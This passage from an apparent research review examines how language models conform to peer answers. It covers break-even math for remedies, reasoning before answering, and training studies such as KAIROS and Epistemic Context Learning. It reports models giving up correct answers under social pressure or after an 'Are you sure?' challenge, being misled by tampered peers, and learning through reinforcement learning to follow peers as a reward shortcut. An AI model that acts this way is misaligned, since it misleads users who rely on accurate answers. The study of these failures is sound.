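Whether a remedy improves accuracy depends on how often the peers are right. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time when it answers alone. Its peers are unanimous and have a probability q of being right, whether or not the model is. The model always keeps a right answer when they agree with it. On the MMLU figures, Reflection has two effects on accuracy:

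gain when the model is right and its peers are wrong = 0.7 × 0.079 × (1 − q)

loss when the model is wrong and its peers are right = 0.3 × 0.153 × q

Reflection raises accuracy only if the peers are right less than about 55% of the time. It raises accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points if they are right 30% of the time, but lowers it by about 3.6 points if they are right 90% of the time.

The break-even value of q depends on the method and the model. For the same model, it is about 0.67 for Question Distillation and between 0.49 and 0.53 for the other three immediate-answer methods. It would be about 0.73 for Reflection in Qu and colleagues' longer conversation. If the changes in Resistance and Receptivity stayed the same, the single-prompt version of Reflection would help a model that is right 90% of the time whenever q is below about 0.82, because such a model has fewer mistakes for its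 peers to correct.

Unanimous peers are often more reliable than the break-even points for the five methods in Hussain and Nielbo's test. Suppose four peers each have 70% accuracy on a four-option question, and their errors are independent and evenly spread over the wrong options. All four give the right answer 24% of the time and the same wrong answer about 0.03% of the time, so when they agree, they are almost certainly right. Even four copies of one model that always made the same mistakes would be right 70% of the time, which is above all five break-even points.

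These remedies are therefore most useful when the peers are unusually bad, for example because someone has tampered with them or they all rely on the same false source. The calculation also assumes that the peers are no worse on the questions the model gets wrong, but hard questions tend to be hard for everyone. This reduces both the loss from ignoring the peers and the gain, since the peers are then less likely to be wrong when the model is right.

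### Reasoning before answering

A model that works out its own answer can compare it with its peers' answers. In Soffer and colleagues' experiments, chain-of-thought reasoning halved conformity to a wrong majority, from 13.3% to 6.7%, and made group labels matter less. With reasoning, the rate was 8.1% when the wrong majority came from the model's own group and 5.6% when it came from another group, and neither differed significantly from 6.7%. These figures cover only wrong majorities, so they don't show whether reasoning also made models less willing to accept a correction.

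Hussain and Nielbo's results with reasoning depended on the type of question. They divided MMLU's 57 subjects into 20 where a model can usually derive the answer, such as mathematics, physics and accounting, and 37 that mostly test recall, such as history and law.

| Subjects | Measure | No remedy | Reasoning first | Change (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derivable | Resistance | 70.7% | 77.9% | +7.2 (2.0 to 12.4) |
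| Derivable | Receptivity | 62.9% | 72.5% | +9.6 (0.4 to 19.2) |
| Recall | Resistance | 76.3% | 77.1% | +0.9 (−4.1 to 6.4) |
| Recall | Receptivity | 57.9% | 56.7% | −1.3 (−7.4 to 5.0) |

Reasoning improved both measures on the derivable subjects and made little difference to either on the recall subjects. Hussain and Nielbo argue that this is because a derivation gives the model evidence that doesn't come from its peers. This would also explain why reasoning lowered Receptivity on the other two tests. SimpleQA tests facts that a model can't derive. GPQA answers can often be derived, but these models got most of the questions wrong without reasoning, so many of their derivations were probably wrong too.

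They divided the subjects after seeing the difference between the three tests, which could have biased the split. They gave their written rule to a rater who knew nothing about the study, and the rater agreed on 56 of the 57 subjects, so the rule is clear. The result still needs testing on new questions.

The 9.6-point gain in Receptivity may come at least partly from reasoning rather than from better use of peers. A model counted as initially wrong on a question if its immediate answer was wrong. Given 2,048 tokens to think, it might have solved the question without any peers, and this would still count as accepting a correction. Having the models reason alone would show how much of the gain comes from reasoning.

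Qu and colleagues' experiment avoids this problem because the models reasoned before both answers, so an answer counted as initially wrong only if the model got it wrong after reasoning. Reasoning still helped when peers were wrong, cutting the share of correct answers that models gave up from 63.9% to 36.5%. But it made models less likely to correct their mistakes when all the peers were right, even though the questions included logic puzzles and other problems whose answers can be worked out.

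The models' first chain of thought also stayed in the conversation, and Qu and colleagues suggest that a wrong one gave the model a reason to keep its wrong answer. This counts against Hussain and Nielbo's advice that, where a task allows it, a model should derive its answer before it sees its peers' answers. Qu and colleagues tested only small models, so the advice may still be right for models that usually derive the correct answer. A calculator or a program that checks the answer would be a safer source of independent evidence, because it doesn't rely on the model's reasoning. Hussain and Nielbo expect such tools to improve both measures but haven't tested them.

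### Training for both right and wrong challenges

Training can teach a model when to change its answer, as long as the examples include both good and bad reasons to do so. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, created such examples from conversations between two small models about trivia questions. At each turn, a model wrote several alternative replies, which split the conversation into branches. The researchers scored each reply by how many correct answers appeared in it and in the branches that followed. They trained models to prefer the higher-scoring of two replies, using equal numbers of cases where the model should keep its answer and cases where it should change it.

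They compared this balanced training with training on only one kind of case. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-70B adopted false claims that someone argued for, and its accuracy on trivia questions before and after a user asked "Are you sure?"

| Training | False claims adopted | Accuracy before challenge | Accuracy after challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 73.1% | 40.1% |
| Accept only | 85.8% | 65.2% | 55.7% |
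| Resist only | 15.1% | 43.9% | 43.5% |
| Balanced | 22.7% | 73.2% | 73.4% |

Training the model only to resist false claims made it hardest to mislead, but its accuracy before the challenge was much lower. That accuracy had a standard deviation of 27.8 points between training runs, so a failed run may explain much of the drop. Balanced training preserved the model's accuracy but left it slightly less resistant to false claims than resistance-only training did.

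Another test contained equal numbers of right and wrong challenges, so a model that always kept its current answer, or always switched, would score 50%. Balanced training raised average accuracy across three models from 48.9% to 63.9%. Simply making the models more likely to keep their answers, or more likely to switch, couldn't produce that improvement, so the training must have made them more selective. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that the trained models switched when they assigned a high probability to the proposed answer and a low probability to the current one. Each challenge came from a single speaker, so the result may not apply to a unanimous group.

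*LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (Song, Pala and colleagues, 2025) tested training in a group setting, using a benchmark called KAIROS. In each quiz, a model sees how three to six peers answered four earlier questions and the current one. Some peers support the answer the model gave alone, and others oppose it with a right or wrong alternative. The study compared two kinds of training on five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning taught the models to reproduce correct answers. Reinforcement learning had a model try each question several times and rewarded the attempts that ended in the right answer. The table gives averages calculated from the published results, weighted by the number of questions.

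| Training | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with peers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 51% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 53% | 44% |
| Reinforcement learning, with peers in the training prompts | 66% | 61% |

Reinforcement learning raised accuracy by about 10 points whether the models answered alone or with peers. The drop caused by peers stayed at about 5 points, so training did not clearly make the models better at handling the group. Some of the gain may come from reasoning, since the trained models reasoned before answering, while the untrained ones had to reply with just an answer. Prompts had less effect, with accuracy in the presence of peers at 52% for an empowered persona and 48% for reflection.

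Supervised fine-tuning seems to have taught the models to rely on their peers. The share of wrong answers they corrected rose by about 7 percentage points, but the share of right answers they kept fell by about 16.

The choice of training prompts also mattered. After reinforcement learning on prompts without peers, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on logic questions fell from 83.5% alone to 65.3% with peers. After reinforcement learning that included peers, its accuracy fell only from 76.7% to 74.3%.

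Reinforcement learning can also make a model depend on its peers if following them is an easy way to earn the reward. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) trained small models with two peers, one always right and one always wrong. After training, Qwen2.5-3B solved 73.0% of a set of maths problems when it could see the peers' answers. When both peers were wrong, it solved only 5.4%, compared with 51.4% for the untrained model without peers.

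The models also made little use of the peers' track records. When Zhou and colleagues swapped the peers' roles, so that the one who had always been right was now wrong, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy fell only to 62.2%. It should have fallen much further if the model had relied on the previously reliable peer.

Zhou and colleagues' remedy splits the task in two. The model first receives only the peers' past answers and writes a summary of how reliable each peer is. It then receives this summary, the new question and the peers' new answers. Even without further training, this raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on programming questions from 50.0% to 75.7%. The researchers also trained models with an extra reward for naming the reliable peer. With the full method, a model with 4 billion parameters outperformed one with 30 billion that wasn't given the peers' history.

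Hussain and Nielbo's prompts lacked information, such as a track record, that could distinguish peers who make identical claims. But the 50.0% and 75.7% figures come from a test in which the reliable peer was never wrong. Real peers make mistakes, and a model that has learned to trust one may follow it when it is wrong, as models did in Weng and colleagues' Trust test.
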